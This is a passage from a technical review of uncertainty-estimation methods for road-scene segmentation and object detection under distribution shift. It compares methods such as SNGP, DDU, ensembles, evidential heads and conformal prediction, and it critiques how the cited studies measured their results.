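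The scores also pool the results from all conditions, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 pixels correctly at midday and 50 of 100 at dusk. It gives every midday pixel the same low uncertainty and every dusk pixel the same high one. These values can't separate correct pixels from incorrect ones within either scene, yet the pooled AUROC is 0.74. An AUROC of 0.85 on CARLA-C therefore doesn't mean that the estimate distinguishes errors from correct predictions equally well within a single evening.

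SNGP may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper's appendix lists 10 hidden dimensions for SNGP's Gaussian process layer on CIFAR-10 and 128 for segmentation. If these are the numbers of random features, they are far below the 1,024 that SNGP's developers used, and the layer would have approximated distance much more coarsely.

### Why feature density says little about correctness

DDU did worst in this comparison, with an AUROC of 0.467 on CARLA-C, slightly below the 0.5 of a random ranking. Its density score measures how common a set of features is in the training data, but whether a prediction is right depends largely on where those features lie relative to the boundary between classes.

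Suppose one feature separates vans from estate cars. Vans cluster around −2 and estate cars around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An object at 0 could be either, so the network will misclassify about half of the objects there. An object at 5 is almost certainly an estate car. But the density at 0 is 24 times the density at 5, so DDU assigns far more uncertainty to the object at 5 than to the one at 0.

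Postels and colleagues similarly argue that features carry information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. They also expect density to understate a prediction's uncertainty because it leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights.

DDU can be defended on the grounds that its density was never meant to rank all errors, because softmax entropy covers ambiguous input. Postels and colleagues scored only the density. A vehicle using DDU would still have the softmax, which would probably rank errors about as well as the ordinary baseline. The density would serve as a separate alarm for unfamiliar input, though the engineer would have to decide how to act when the two signals disagree.

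There is also reason to doubt this version of DDU. In the same paper, it did poorly even at the task it was designed for. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers was 0.663, while Mukhoti and colleagues, who developed DDU, reported 0.979. Postels and colleagues used published code for SNGP and DUQ but list none for DDU, and their networks had fewer features. On CARLA-C, the networks make more mistakes in the dark, so a density that only fell as the light faded should have scored above 0.5 in the pooled test. DDU's design explains why it ranks errors badly, but perhaps not why it did worse than chance.

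### Calibration gives a more favourable picture of SNGP

SNGP looks much better when the test is calibration. Its developers measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the same kinds of distorted photographs:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax baseline | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| MC dropout | 0.099 | 0.136 | 0.046 |
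| Deep ensemble | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.047 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.050 |

SNGP nearly matches the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10-C, has less than half the ensemble's error on CIFAR-100-C, and matches it on ImageNet-C. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and out-of-distribution detection, although they rate it slightly lower for detection.

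On CIFAR-100-C, SNGP is far better calibrated than the ensemble in tests by SNGP's developers, but it achieves less than half of the ensemble's gain in error ranking in tests by Postels and colleagues. Both results can be right. Networks are usually overconfident on distorted images, so a method that lowers confidence on every prediction will reduce ECE even if it is no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. SNGP's tuned variance acts much like temperature scaling, and the ordinary ensemble had no equivalent adjustment.

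The improvement also seems to come from the output layer. Without spectral normalisation, the Gaussian process layer had errors of 0.100, 0.059 and 0.049 on the three datasets, almost the same as the full method. These results are therefore only weak evidence that preserving distance in the hidden layers helps.

The log score, where lower is better, depends on accuracy as well as confidence. SNGP beats the ensemble on both CIFAR datasets but not on ImageNet-C, where the softmax scores 3.21, SNGP 3.03 and the ensemble 2.82. SNGP therefore achieves 46% of the ensemble's improvement over the softmax. Part of the ensemble's lead comes from its higher accuracy on the distorted images, 44.9% against SNGP's 41.1%.

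Even for a single metric and a single network, the result depends on which uncertainty score one calculates. SNGP's AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.960 using the highest class probability. It rose to 0.984 using the Dempster–Shafer score, which for $K$ classes with logits $z_k$ is

$$u=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This is the evidential uncertainty $K/S$ with $e^{z_k}$ as the evidence for class $k$. Postels and colleagues used this score for SNGP. For the ensemble and MC dropout they used mutual information, which leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. Many errors come from ambiguous pixels, so this choice may have understated how well those two methods can rank errors.

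Changing the training images improved calibration more than changing the output layer did. With AugMix data augmentation, an ordinary softmax network had an ECE of 0.035 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.092 for the ensemble without AugMix. Adding SNGP to the AugMix-trained network lowered its ECE to 0.026. AugMix adds no inference time, but its alterations may resemble the test distortions more than they resemble real weather.

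### Can temperature scaling close the gap?

Temperature scaling closes part of the gap in calibration. In the 2019 tests by Ovadia and colleagues on distorted ImageNet photographs, it improved calibration about a third as much as an ensemble of ten models did.

A single temperature has to suit every condition, even though the best value can differ between them. Suppose that in a two-class problem, predictions with a logit of 4 are right 93.5% of the time in clear weather. A temperature of 1.5 gives that confidence. If predictions with the same logit are right only 80% of the time in fog, the temperature would have to be 2.9. An engineer could tune it on labelled images taken in fog, but the vehicle would then need to detect fog to switch temperatures.

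Temperature scaling helps even less with error ranking, because it cannot change the order of the predictions when there are two classes and usually changes it only slightly when there are more.

Conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of possible labels, also depends on conditions staying the same. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whichever network is used. But the guarantee requires the images used for calibration to be statistically interchangeable with those the vehicle records later, and a change in the weather breaks that condition.

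### Are several passes worth it after a shift?

If rescaling one pass is not enough, several passes might do better, but recent results suggest the benefit is hard to predict. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) trained the segmentation network Mask2Former on either Cityscapes or VIPER, a set of simulated driving scenes, and tested it on both. They compared an ordinary single pass with MC dropout, test-time augmentation (running the network on altered copies of the image, such as a mirrored one), and predictions carried over from earlier video frames. Including combinations of these methods, they tested 39 configurations with three backbones.

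Performance collapsed when the network moved from one dataset to the other, whichever method supplied the uncertainty. Sampling improved on the single pass by double-digit percentages in some tests, particularly in calibration for semantic segmentation and in detecting unfamiliar objects. It did less well in panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects such as two adjacent cars. The single pass was often better at identifying images with many errors, and in one extreme case sampling made calibration 100% worse.

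The relative benefit of sampling varied about as much when the dataset or backbone changed as it did under distribution shift. Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with the single-pass baseline when mistakes are not critical. DINOv2, a large pretrained backbone, was not clearly more robust, though they had difficulty training it.

The predictions from earlier frames were especially good at revealing unfamiliar objects, but the test made this easy. Smith and Ferrie added an object to the current frame only, so that frame always differed from the earlier ones where the object appeared. A real deer standing by the road would usually appear in the earlier frames too.

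U-SEG does not include deep ensembles, SNGP or DDU, so it cannot show how they compare. For identifying images with errors, it also reports each configuration's results using whichever uncertainty measure performed best. An engineer would have to choose a measure in advance, without labelled images from the new conditions.

### Learning from unlabelled images of new places

Collecting images of new conditions takes less work than labelling them. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) uses such unlabelled images to teach a network where it is likely to be wrong. Each class has a prototype, the average direction of its features in the labelled images. The network gives each pixel the class of the most similar prototype, but marks the pixel as uncertain if that similarity is below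 a threshold.

To set the threshold, training makes two versions of an unlabelled image with different crops and colours, and the network labels both. If 70% of the pixels get the same label in both versions, the threshold is set so that the 70% with the highest similarity count as certain. The next training step makes the predictions for those pixels more consistent and ignores the uncertain ones, which separates the two groups further. Without additional losses to keep the features spread out, the network could collapse onto a few prototypes and give every pixel the same label in both versions.

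Williams and colleagues trained on labelled Cityscapes images and tested in London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands. Objects that Cityscapes does not define, such as horses and lochs, always count as errors. An ordinary network labelled 57% of the pixels correctly in London, 54% in the New Forest and 39% in the Highlands. They also tested on KITTI and BDD, two other collections of real road scenes. The table gives the AUROC for error ranking.

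| Method | London | New Forest | Highlands | KITTI | BDD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax with tuned temperature | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.785 | 0.706 |
| MC dropout, eight passes | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.864 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.845 | 0.758 |
| Feature density | 0.483 | 0.565 | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| Training on unlabelled images | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.888 | 0.835 |
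| The same, with London images first | – | 0.880 | 0.859 | – | – |

Williams and colleagues used an official implementation of the feature-density method, which is the same type of method as DDU, and it still performed close to chance on real roads. This makes it less likely that DDU's low scores were caused by the way Postels and colleagues implemented it.

More surprisingly, the ensemble ranked errors worse than the softmax in all three British locations, and an ensemble of ten did no better there than an ensemble of five. These scores use the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. Using mutual information instead gave the ensemble of five an even lower AUROC on all five datasets, which supports the suspicion that mutual information understates how well an ensemble can rank errors.

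The choice of labelled data mattered more than the choice between softmax and ensemble. When Williams and colleagues replaced Cityscapes with the larger and more varied BDD as the labelled training set, the ensemble's AUROC in the Highlands rose from 0.629 to 0.862 and the softmax's rose from 0.674 to 0.810. The ensemble was then slightly better than the new method, which reached 0.855 with London images first.

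The comparison favours the new method because only it trained on images from each test location, but part of its improvement doesn't depend on those images. In London, the prototypes alone raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.803, and adding the unlabelled images raised it to 0.895. The same training procedure with Cityscapes images gave only 0.793, so the further gain came from the London images rather than from the extra training.

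AUROC can be high even when the camera is no longer useful. With its best threshold in the Highlands, the method handled 78% of pixels safely, meaning that its predictions for them were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. Only 43% of pixels had predictions that were correct and certain. For the other 57%, a vehicle would have to rely on other sensors or slow down.

Williams and colleagues also tested on WildDash, a collection of road scenes from around the world that includes bad weather and night driving. The network trained on unlabelled Highlands images had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.803 for the best alternative, an ensemble of five. Its training included no WildDash images, so its ability to detect its own mistakes carried over to some new conditions. The result covers the whole collection and does not show how well the method works at night or in rain separately.

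The best threshold for one British location also worked at another, where using it lowered a combined measure of precision and recall by less than 0.2%. This is a practical advantage over density methods, which normally require an engineer to choose the threshold on separate images.

On a V100, the method took 5.5 ms per image and the ordinary network took 6.3 ms. The method replaces the final layer rather than adding a second network, and the two ran at almost the same speed on a laptop processor, so it is safest to treat them as equally fast. MC dropout took 51 ms. The ensemble of five took 37 ms with all members in memory and 190 ms when the computer loaded them one at a time.

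The method's main weakness is that it treats matching predictions as a sign that they are correct. If the network labels a dark sky as a building in both versions of an image, training makes the network more confident in that mistake. An engineer still needs some labelled images from the new conditions to find such errors.

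## Do the methods work in object detectors?

Most of the tests so far used networks that make one prediction per image or per pixel, so every mistake had an uncertainty value. An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes, and the number of boxes depends on what it finds. Each box has a position, a class and a confidence score, and the position can be wrong even when the class is right.

A detector also considers far more candidates than there are objects. CenterNet, which several uncertainty methods build on, divides a camera image of 1,280 by 384 pixels into a grid of 320 by 96 cells. For each class, it estimates how likely each of these 30,720 cells is to contain the centre of an object, and by default it reports at most 50 objects. Several nearby candidates often correspond to the same car. Many detectors remove these duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with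 the highest score and deletes others that overlap it strongly. The deleted boxes could have shown how much the estimated position varies.

A missed object has no box, so it has no uncertainty estimate. Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 pedestrians and also draws ten boxes around signposts. If those ten boxes have higher uncertainty than the 70 correct ones, the AUROC for error ranking is a perfect 1, even though the detector missed 30 pedestrians.

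*Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning* (Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate output for finding missed objects. Its detectors use laser scans, in one case combined with camera images, and work on a grid seen from above. The extra output applies to cells whose object probability is below 5%, which the detector would normally discard. It uses each cell's features, probability and uncertainty to estimate whether the detector missed an object there, which can only work if the features still contain some trace of the object. The paper reports a 5% improvement over other uncertainty methods at this task.

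### Class centroids on a grid

*CertainNet* (Gasperini, Haug and colleagues, 2021), an early single-pass detector, combines CenterNet with DUQ, which measures distance to class centroids. It applies DUQ at every cell and uses the largest kernel value as the object's score. DUQ's uncertainty here refers to whether the object exists.

The detector derives its other uncertainties from neighbouring cells. The object's location is fairly certain if the scores form a sharp peak, but a broad peak suggests that it isn't. To estimate size uncertainty, the method compares the boxes that nearby cells predict. Suppose the chosen box is 40 pixels wide and three equally weighted cells predict widths of 36, 40 and 44. The typical difference from the chosen width is 3.3 pixels, so the width uncertainty is about 8%. Class uncertainty rises when the second-best class scores nearly as high as the best.

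DUQ needed several changes to train on a grid with so few objects. The most important was to replace its gradient penalty with a penalty on the distance between an object's features and its class centroid. This raised average precision (AP), a measure of detection accuracy, from 76.4% to 87.3% for cars. But the gradient penalty had protected DUQ against feature collapse, and the new penalty doesn't force unfamiliar objects to have different features from familiar ones.

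Gasperini and colleagues trained on KITTI, which was recorded in Germany. They tested on BDD100K, from the United States, and nuImages, from Boston and Singapore. Both test datasets include bad weather and night driving. The table gives results for cars, with AUROC and ECE calculated from the uncertainty about whether a detected object is real.

| Test data and method | AP | Error AUROC | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
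| **KITTI** | | | |
| CenterNet | 89.2% | 0.967 | 0.105 |
| Ensemble of five | 89.8% | 0.871 | 0.169 |
| CertainNet | 89.4% | 0.980 | 0.046 |
| **BDD100K** | | | |
| CenterNet | 34.5% | 0.917 | 0.078 |
| Ensemble of five | 26.8% | 0.920 | 0.256 |
| CertainNet | 40.9% | 0.912 | 0.049 |
| **nuImages** | | | |
| CenterNet | 43.9% | 0.916 | 0.055 |
| Ensemble of five | 35.3% | 0.930 | 0.177 |
| CertainNet | 53.1% | 0.942 | 0.078 |

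CertainNet found cars in unfamiliar places more accurately than the other methods, but its uncertainty estimates were not consistently better. On BDD100K they ranked errors slightly worse than CenterNet's ordinary score did, and on nuImages they were less well calibrated. CertainNet's calibration error for position rose from 4.5% on KITTI to 14.8% on BDD100K, while the ensemble's fell from 4.6% to 3.3%.

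The ensemble's five networks may be better detectors than its low AP suggests, because their boxes had to be merged by a clustering rule tuned on KITTI. Gasperini and colleagues blame this rule for the losses on other datasets. The methods also detected different numbers of cars on nuImages (4,905 for CertainNet, 3,714 for CenterNet and 3,229 for the ensemble). A detector that reports only the easier cars can get better uncertainty scores, so these comparisons do not isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

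On a workstation graphics card, CertainNet ran at 16.5 frames per second, compared with 20.2 for CenterNet and 5.1 for the ensemble. CertainNet was fast for 2021 but too slow to process every frame from a 30 Hz camera.

An SNGP output layer would take about as much computation on this grid as in segmentation, because it has to compute a variance for every cell. Computing the variance only for the 50 reported boxes cuts the work from about 32 billion multiplications to 52 million, but the variance then can't affect which boxes the detector keeps.

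Density can also help correct confidence scores after training. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary recalibration improves 3D detectors on familiar data but fails to adapt under distribution shift, and proposes a calibration method that takes density into account.

### Why background dominates an evidential loss

An evidential detector collects evidence for and against an object at each cell. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two amounts of evidence plus one, the object probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With the log-score version of the evidential loss, the penalty at one cell is

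$$\mathcal L=\begin{cases}\psi(\alpha+\beta)-\psi(\alpha)&\text{if the cell contains an object centre}\\ \psi(\alpha+\beta)-\psi(\beta)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

Suppose an image has ten object centres and 30,710 background cells. The network already classifies the background well, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=101$, so each background cell has a penalty of 1/101. It has no evidence either way at the object centres, so each of those has a penalty of 1. In total, the background contributes 304 to the loss and the objects contribute 10. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by making the background slightly more certain than by learning about the objects. Durasov and colleagues say that this imbalance makes detectors underconfident about real objects.

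They address this with focal weighting, a technique from ordinary detectors. It multiplies the penalty at an object centre by $(1-p)^\gamma$ and the penalty elsewhere by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the predicted object probability. With $\gamma=2$, the background contribution in the example falls from 304 to 0.03, while the objects still contribute 2.5. Another factor reduces the penalty for cells close to a true centre, where a small error in position matters less.

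*EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) also gives object cells a larger weight. For an image with ten object centres, its formula makes this weight about ten times the background weight, which offsets only a small part of a 3,071-to-1 imbalance. It therefore adds a focal penalty for the background. Even so, adding the weighting to the other components raised AP for cars on KITTI from 76.4% to 87.3%.

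Changing the loss weights also changes what the scores mean. If 10% of identical-looking cells contain objects, the ordinary log loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.1. Focal weighting with $\gamma=2$ moves the minimum to about 0.3. The class probability therefore needs checking under focal weighting, as does the amount of evidence, which already depends on the designer's regulariser.

On KITTI, Nallapareddy and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.045 for EvCenterNet, 0.058 for CenterNet and 0.017 for an ensemble of five. They also reimplemented CertainNet and measured an ECE of 0.069, worse than CenterNet, whereas Gasperini and colleagues had found CertainNet better calibrated on cars. Nallapareddy and colleagues tested only detection accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, so their results do not show whether EvCenterNet's uncertainty remained reliable there.

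A single-class detector trained with an evidential loss needs an explicit background class. Without one, all the evidence belongs to the only class, so the loss is always zero, as Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) point out in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*.

### Evidence for each edge of a box

Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, apply evidential learning to both the class and the position in YOLOv8, a widely used real-time detector. YOLOv8 doesn't predict the distance to each edge of a box as a single number. It divides the possible distances into 16 bins, numbered 0 to 15, gives each bin a probability and takes the average. Ev-YOLO replaces those probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution. If edge $i$ has evidence $e_{i,k}$ for bin $k$, then

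$$S_i=\sum_{k=0}^{15}(e_{i,k}+1),\qquad u_i=\frac{16}{S_i},\qquad \hat x_i=\sum_{k=0}^{15}k\,\frac{e_{i,k}+1}{S_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the uncertainty and $\hat x_i$ is the predicted distance. During training, a true distance of 5.3 counts as 70% bin 5 and 30% bin 6. For classification, each class has separate evidence for and against its presence.

Low evidence also moves the box. Suppose bins 5 and 6 each have evidence of 24 and the others have none. Then the total $S_i$ is 64 and the uncertainty is 0.25. The evidence is centred on 5.5, but the formula gives 6.0 because the 1 added to every bin pulls the answer towards the middle of the range, at 7.5. On YOLOv8's finest grid, this half-bin shift is four pixels, which matters for a distant pedestrian.

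The regulariser strengthens this pull by suppressing evidence. At full weight it made training collapse, so Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues limited it to a tenth of its usual strength for the box edges.

The detector was the smallest YOLOv8 model, trained on 6,481 KITTI images and tested on the other 1,000, on nuScenes, and on MUSES, a driving dataset with severe weather. The evaluation covered only cars and pedestrians. The AUROC measures how well uncertainty about a box's edges separates boxes that overlap a real object by at least half from those that don't. The comparison uses both the entropy of the bins and the evidential uncertainty $u$.

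| | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mAP, YOLOv8 | 91.0% | 6.1% | 17.8% |
| mAP, Ev-YOLO | 86.3% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| AUROC, YOLOv8 entropy | 0.791 | 0.828 | 0.885 |
| AUROC, Ev-YOLO entropy | 0.944 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| AUROC, Ev-YOLO $u$ | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.935 |
| Class ECE, YOLOv8 | 0.034 | 0.154 | 0.188 |
| Class ECE, Ev-YOLO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Ev-YOLO's edge uncertainty ranks errors much better than YOLOv8's, including under distribution shift. However, the comparison omits YOLOv8's ordinary confidence score, which an engineer would try first, as well as ensembles and MC dropout. Within Ev-YOLO, plain entropy beats the evidential uncertainty value $u$ on all three datasets, so the benefit seems to come more from the new training loss than from $u$.

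The high scores on MUSES warrant caution because the detector hardly works there. Its mAP is below 7%, so it misses most objects or draws many wrong boxes. If many of the wrong boxes have very low confidence scores, they are easy to recognise as errors and bring the ECE close to zero. The paper doesn't state the minimum confidence score for including a box in these tests. It acknowledges that Ev-YOLO is slightly underconfident, which accounts for part of the lower ECE.

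Golovchits and colleagues show how much these easy errors can raise AUROC. In a drone detector that combines visible and infrared images, 85% of candidate detections were wrong. Evidential uncertainty ranked them with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.957 for the detection score. Among detections with a score of at least 0.3, the AUROC fell to 0.82 for evidential uncertainty and 0.87 for the score. The confidence intervals overlap, but there is no sign that evidential uncertainty adds anything for the detections a system would use.

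Ev-YOLO's accuracy on familiar images fell by 4.7 percentage points. This loss may be avoidable. In *Uncertainty Guided Data Curation*, Durasov (2026) added an evidential output to 3D detectors by retraining only a small part of each network, and detection quality barely changed. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues report no running times. The added time should be small, because the box layer has the same number of outputs as before and the class layer has twice as many, but someone would need to measure it on the target chip.

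### Weight uncertainty for each box

Evidential outputs require training, which is a problem if a manufacturer has already tested a detector and cannot change it. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Laplace approximation, which adds a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and leaves the reported boxes unchanged.

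The usual calculation asks how strongly each output depends on the weights. If $g_j$ is the gradient of output $j$ with respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ is the weights' covariance matrix, the output's variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{var}(z_j)\approx g_j^\top\Sigma\,g_j$$

One backward pass gives the gradient of only one output. In Zhang and colleagues' laser-based detector, each box has nine outputs: three for its centre, three for its size, one for its heading and two for its velocity. With an average of 97.3 boxes per scene, the calculation needed about 876 backward passes and took 10.6 seconds.

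Their faster method draws ten random changes to the weights, $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_{10}$, from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. It applies a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of each change and measures the effect:

$$d_i=\frac{f(x;\theta+\varepsilon\eta_i)-f(x;\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ is the trained weights and $f$ gives all the box coordinates. Each forward pass therefore shows how every coordinate of every box responds to one change in the weights. The spread of the ten results gives the variances. The method needs 11 forward passes regardless of the number of boxes in the scene.

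This reduced the time to 542 ms, about the same as MC dropout with ten passes (525 ms). That is still 16 times the interval between frames at 30 Hz, and the method isn't single-pass. The main experiment changes only the weights of the final box layers, so running the earlier layers once and repeating only the last part should save a lot of time.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of variance. For a Gaussian, the standard error is about 47% of the true variance, and with 30 samples it is still 26%. Zhang and colleagues found that using 20 or 30 samples made little difference to their quality measures, but those measures depend only on whether a box's uncertainty is above or below a threshold.

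The estimates are less convincing than the speed-up. The method marked 40% of inaccurate boxes as uncertain, compared with 14% for the full gradient calculation and 9% for MC dropout. But the paper's other figures imply that it marked about 36% of all boxes as uncertain, so it was only slightly better than choosing boxes at random. The method did somewhat better when the Laplace approximation included the whole network, marking about 25% of all boxes and 33% of the inaccurate ones, but the stored matrices grew from 173 to 651 MB for a 35 MB detector.

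The results also depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. The method caught 40% of inaccurate boxes at the chosen value of $10^{-7}$, but only 1% at $10^{-3}$. Zhang and colleagues say that a smaller step approximates the gradient better. A larger step might also change the order of the boxes, so that the subtraction compares two different objects. When the step is very small, rounding may also affect the results. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest possible change to a coordinate of 30 metres is about two millionths of a metre, which becomes 19 metres when divided by $10^{-7}$. An engineer should repeat the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic before relying on it.

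All the tests used nuScenes, the dataset the detector was trained on, so they don't show how the uncertainty changes in an unfamiliar place or with an unfamiliar sensor.

### A comparison with the plain confidence score

The study most directly relevant to a small embedded detector, netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), found that the simplest method worked best. It came from a project on trustworthy edge computing that trained versions of YOLO11n, the smallest YOLO11 model, on Cityscapes and KITTI. The project tested them on BDD100K, nuImages, and versions of Cityscapes with added fog and rain.

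The baseline measured uncertainty as one minus the detector's confidence. The project compared it with an evidential head, several classification heads sharing one network, and MC dropout. The evidential design adds a separate evidence output to the class and box outputs, as Park (2022) had done in *Active Object Detection With Epistemic Uncertainty and Hierarchical Information Aggregation*.

One minus confidence gave the best results on all four measures of uncertainty, including AUROC and a measure based on the risk–coverage curve. The evidential head came close, while the shared-network ensemble and MC dropout were clearly worse. Detection accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods. The speeds below are for a server processor without a graphics card.

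| Method | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---:|---:|
| One minus confidence | about 21 | 48 ms |
| Evidential head | about 19 | 53 ms |
| Several classification heads | about 16 | 63 ms |
| MC dropout | under 7 | over 143 ms |

The processor was an AMD EPYC, which is very different from an embedded chip, so only the relative speeds are useful for a vehicle, and even those depend on the hardware. On an A100 graphics card, the baseline reached about 750 frames per second and MC dropout about 200.

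The study provides little evidence about full deep ensembles because its ensemble members shared everything except the classification heads, which left little room for their predictions to differ. MC dropout likewise reran only the classification head. The study tested only one model, a nano-sized one, so it can't show whether a larger detector would benefit more.

Some of the difference may come from how the project calculated uncertainty. In an earlier stage of the work, described in netidee's *Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches* (2025), the project used entropy for the ensemble and MC dropout but one minus confidence for the baseline, an ordinary detector. When it applied entropy to the baseline, those uncertainty estimates became much worse too. YOLO detectors estimate the probability of each class separately, and a probability of 0.05 has the same entropy as one of 0.95,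 so a doubtful box can look as certain as a clear one. Using one minus the average confidence for the ensemble and MC dropout would be a fairer test.

The study also leaves out uncertainty about position, which GroupEnsemble, for example, estimates for each coordinate. The ordinary score is a strong baseline for deciding whether to accept a detection, but a planner that must account for how far a pedestrian might extend into the road also needs an estimate of position uncertainty.

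### Is aleatoric uncertainty more useful for a single box?

Estimating position errors from aleatoric uncertainty takes little computation. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* that aleatoric uncertainty is also more informative than epistemic uncertainty about individual detections. They say that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data and the model improve, while blur, distance and partly hidden objects continue to make some boxes harder to predict than others.

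The detector predicts a variance for each box coordinate and is trained with the same kind of loss that Kendall and Gal used for depth. Conformal prediction then turns the variances into intervals. On a set of labelled images, it divides each error by the predicted standard deviation and finds a multiple that covers the chosen share of errors. If that multiple is 2, an edge with a predicted standard deviation of 1 pixel gets an interval of ±2 pixels, and an edge with one of 10 pixels gets ±20. Without the variances, conformal prediction would give every edge an interval of the same width.

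Ries and colleagues tested this on KITTI and BDD100K, then ran the detector trained on BDD100K on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They allowed each coordinate to fall outside its interval 10% of the time, so the guaranteed coverage for all four together is only 60%. Actual coverage was about 70% on all three datasets. Using the predicted variances improved the overlap between the outer limit of the interval and the true box by 5.4 percentage points on KITTI, 3.0 on BDD100K and 5.7 on CODA. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore remained useful on CODA's shifted data.

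The CODA test is easier than driving into unfamiliar conditions, because Ries and colleagues used 80% of its detections to set the width of the intervals. A vehicle wouldn't have labelled images from a new place in advance. The test also covers only the eight classes that CODA shares with BDD100K, so it leaves out new kinds of object. Ries and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect of the shift. They suggest in their results section that the variances help most on CODA, but say in their limitations section that the benefit is smaller there.

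The experiment doesn't compare the method with any estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so it cannot show which kind of uncertainty is more informative. The argument is also incomplete, because epistemic uncertainty can be low on average and still be high for a rare object, such as an overturned lorry. Kendall and Gal's experiments showed that aleatoric uncertainty is not a reliable sign of unfamiliar input.

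Durasov and colleagues trained detectors on nuScenes and tested whether average uncertainty could identify scenes from Waymo's dataset, which was recorded in other places with different sensors. Averaged over three detectors, the AUROC was 0.66 for evidential uncertainty, 0.57 for an ensemble of five and 0.44, worse than chance, for plain entropy. For finding badly placed boxes, the AUROC was only 0.62 for the evidential detector and 0.57 for the ensemble. An estimate that helps to identify unfamiliar scenes may therefore do little to show which boxes in them are wrong.
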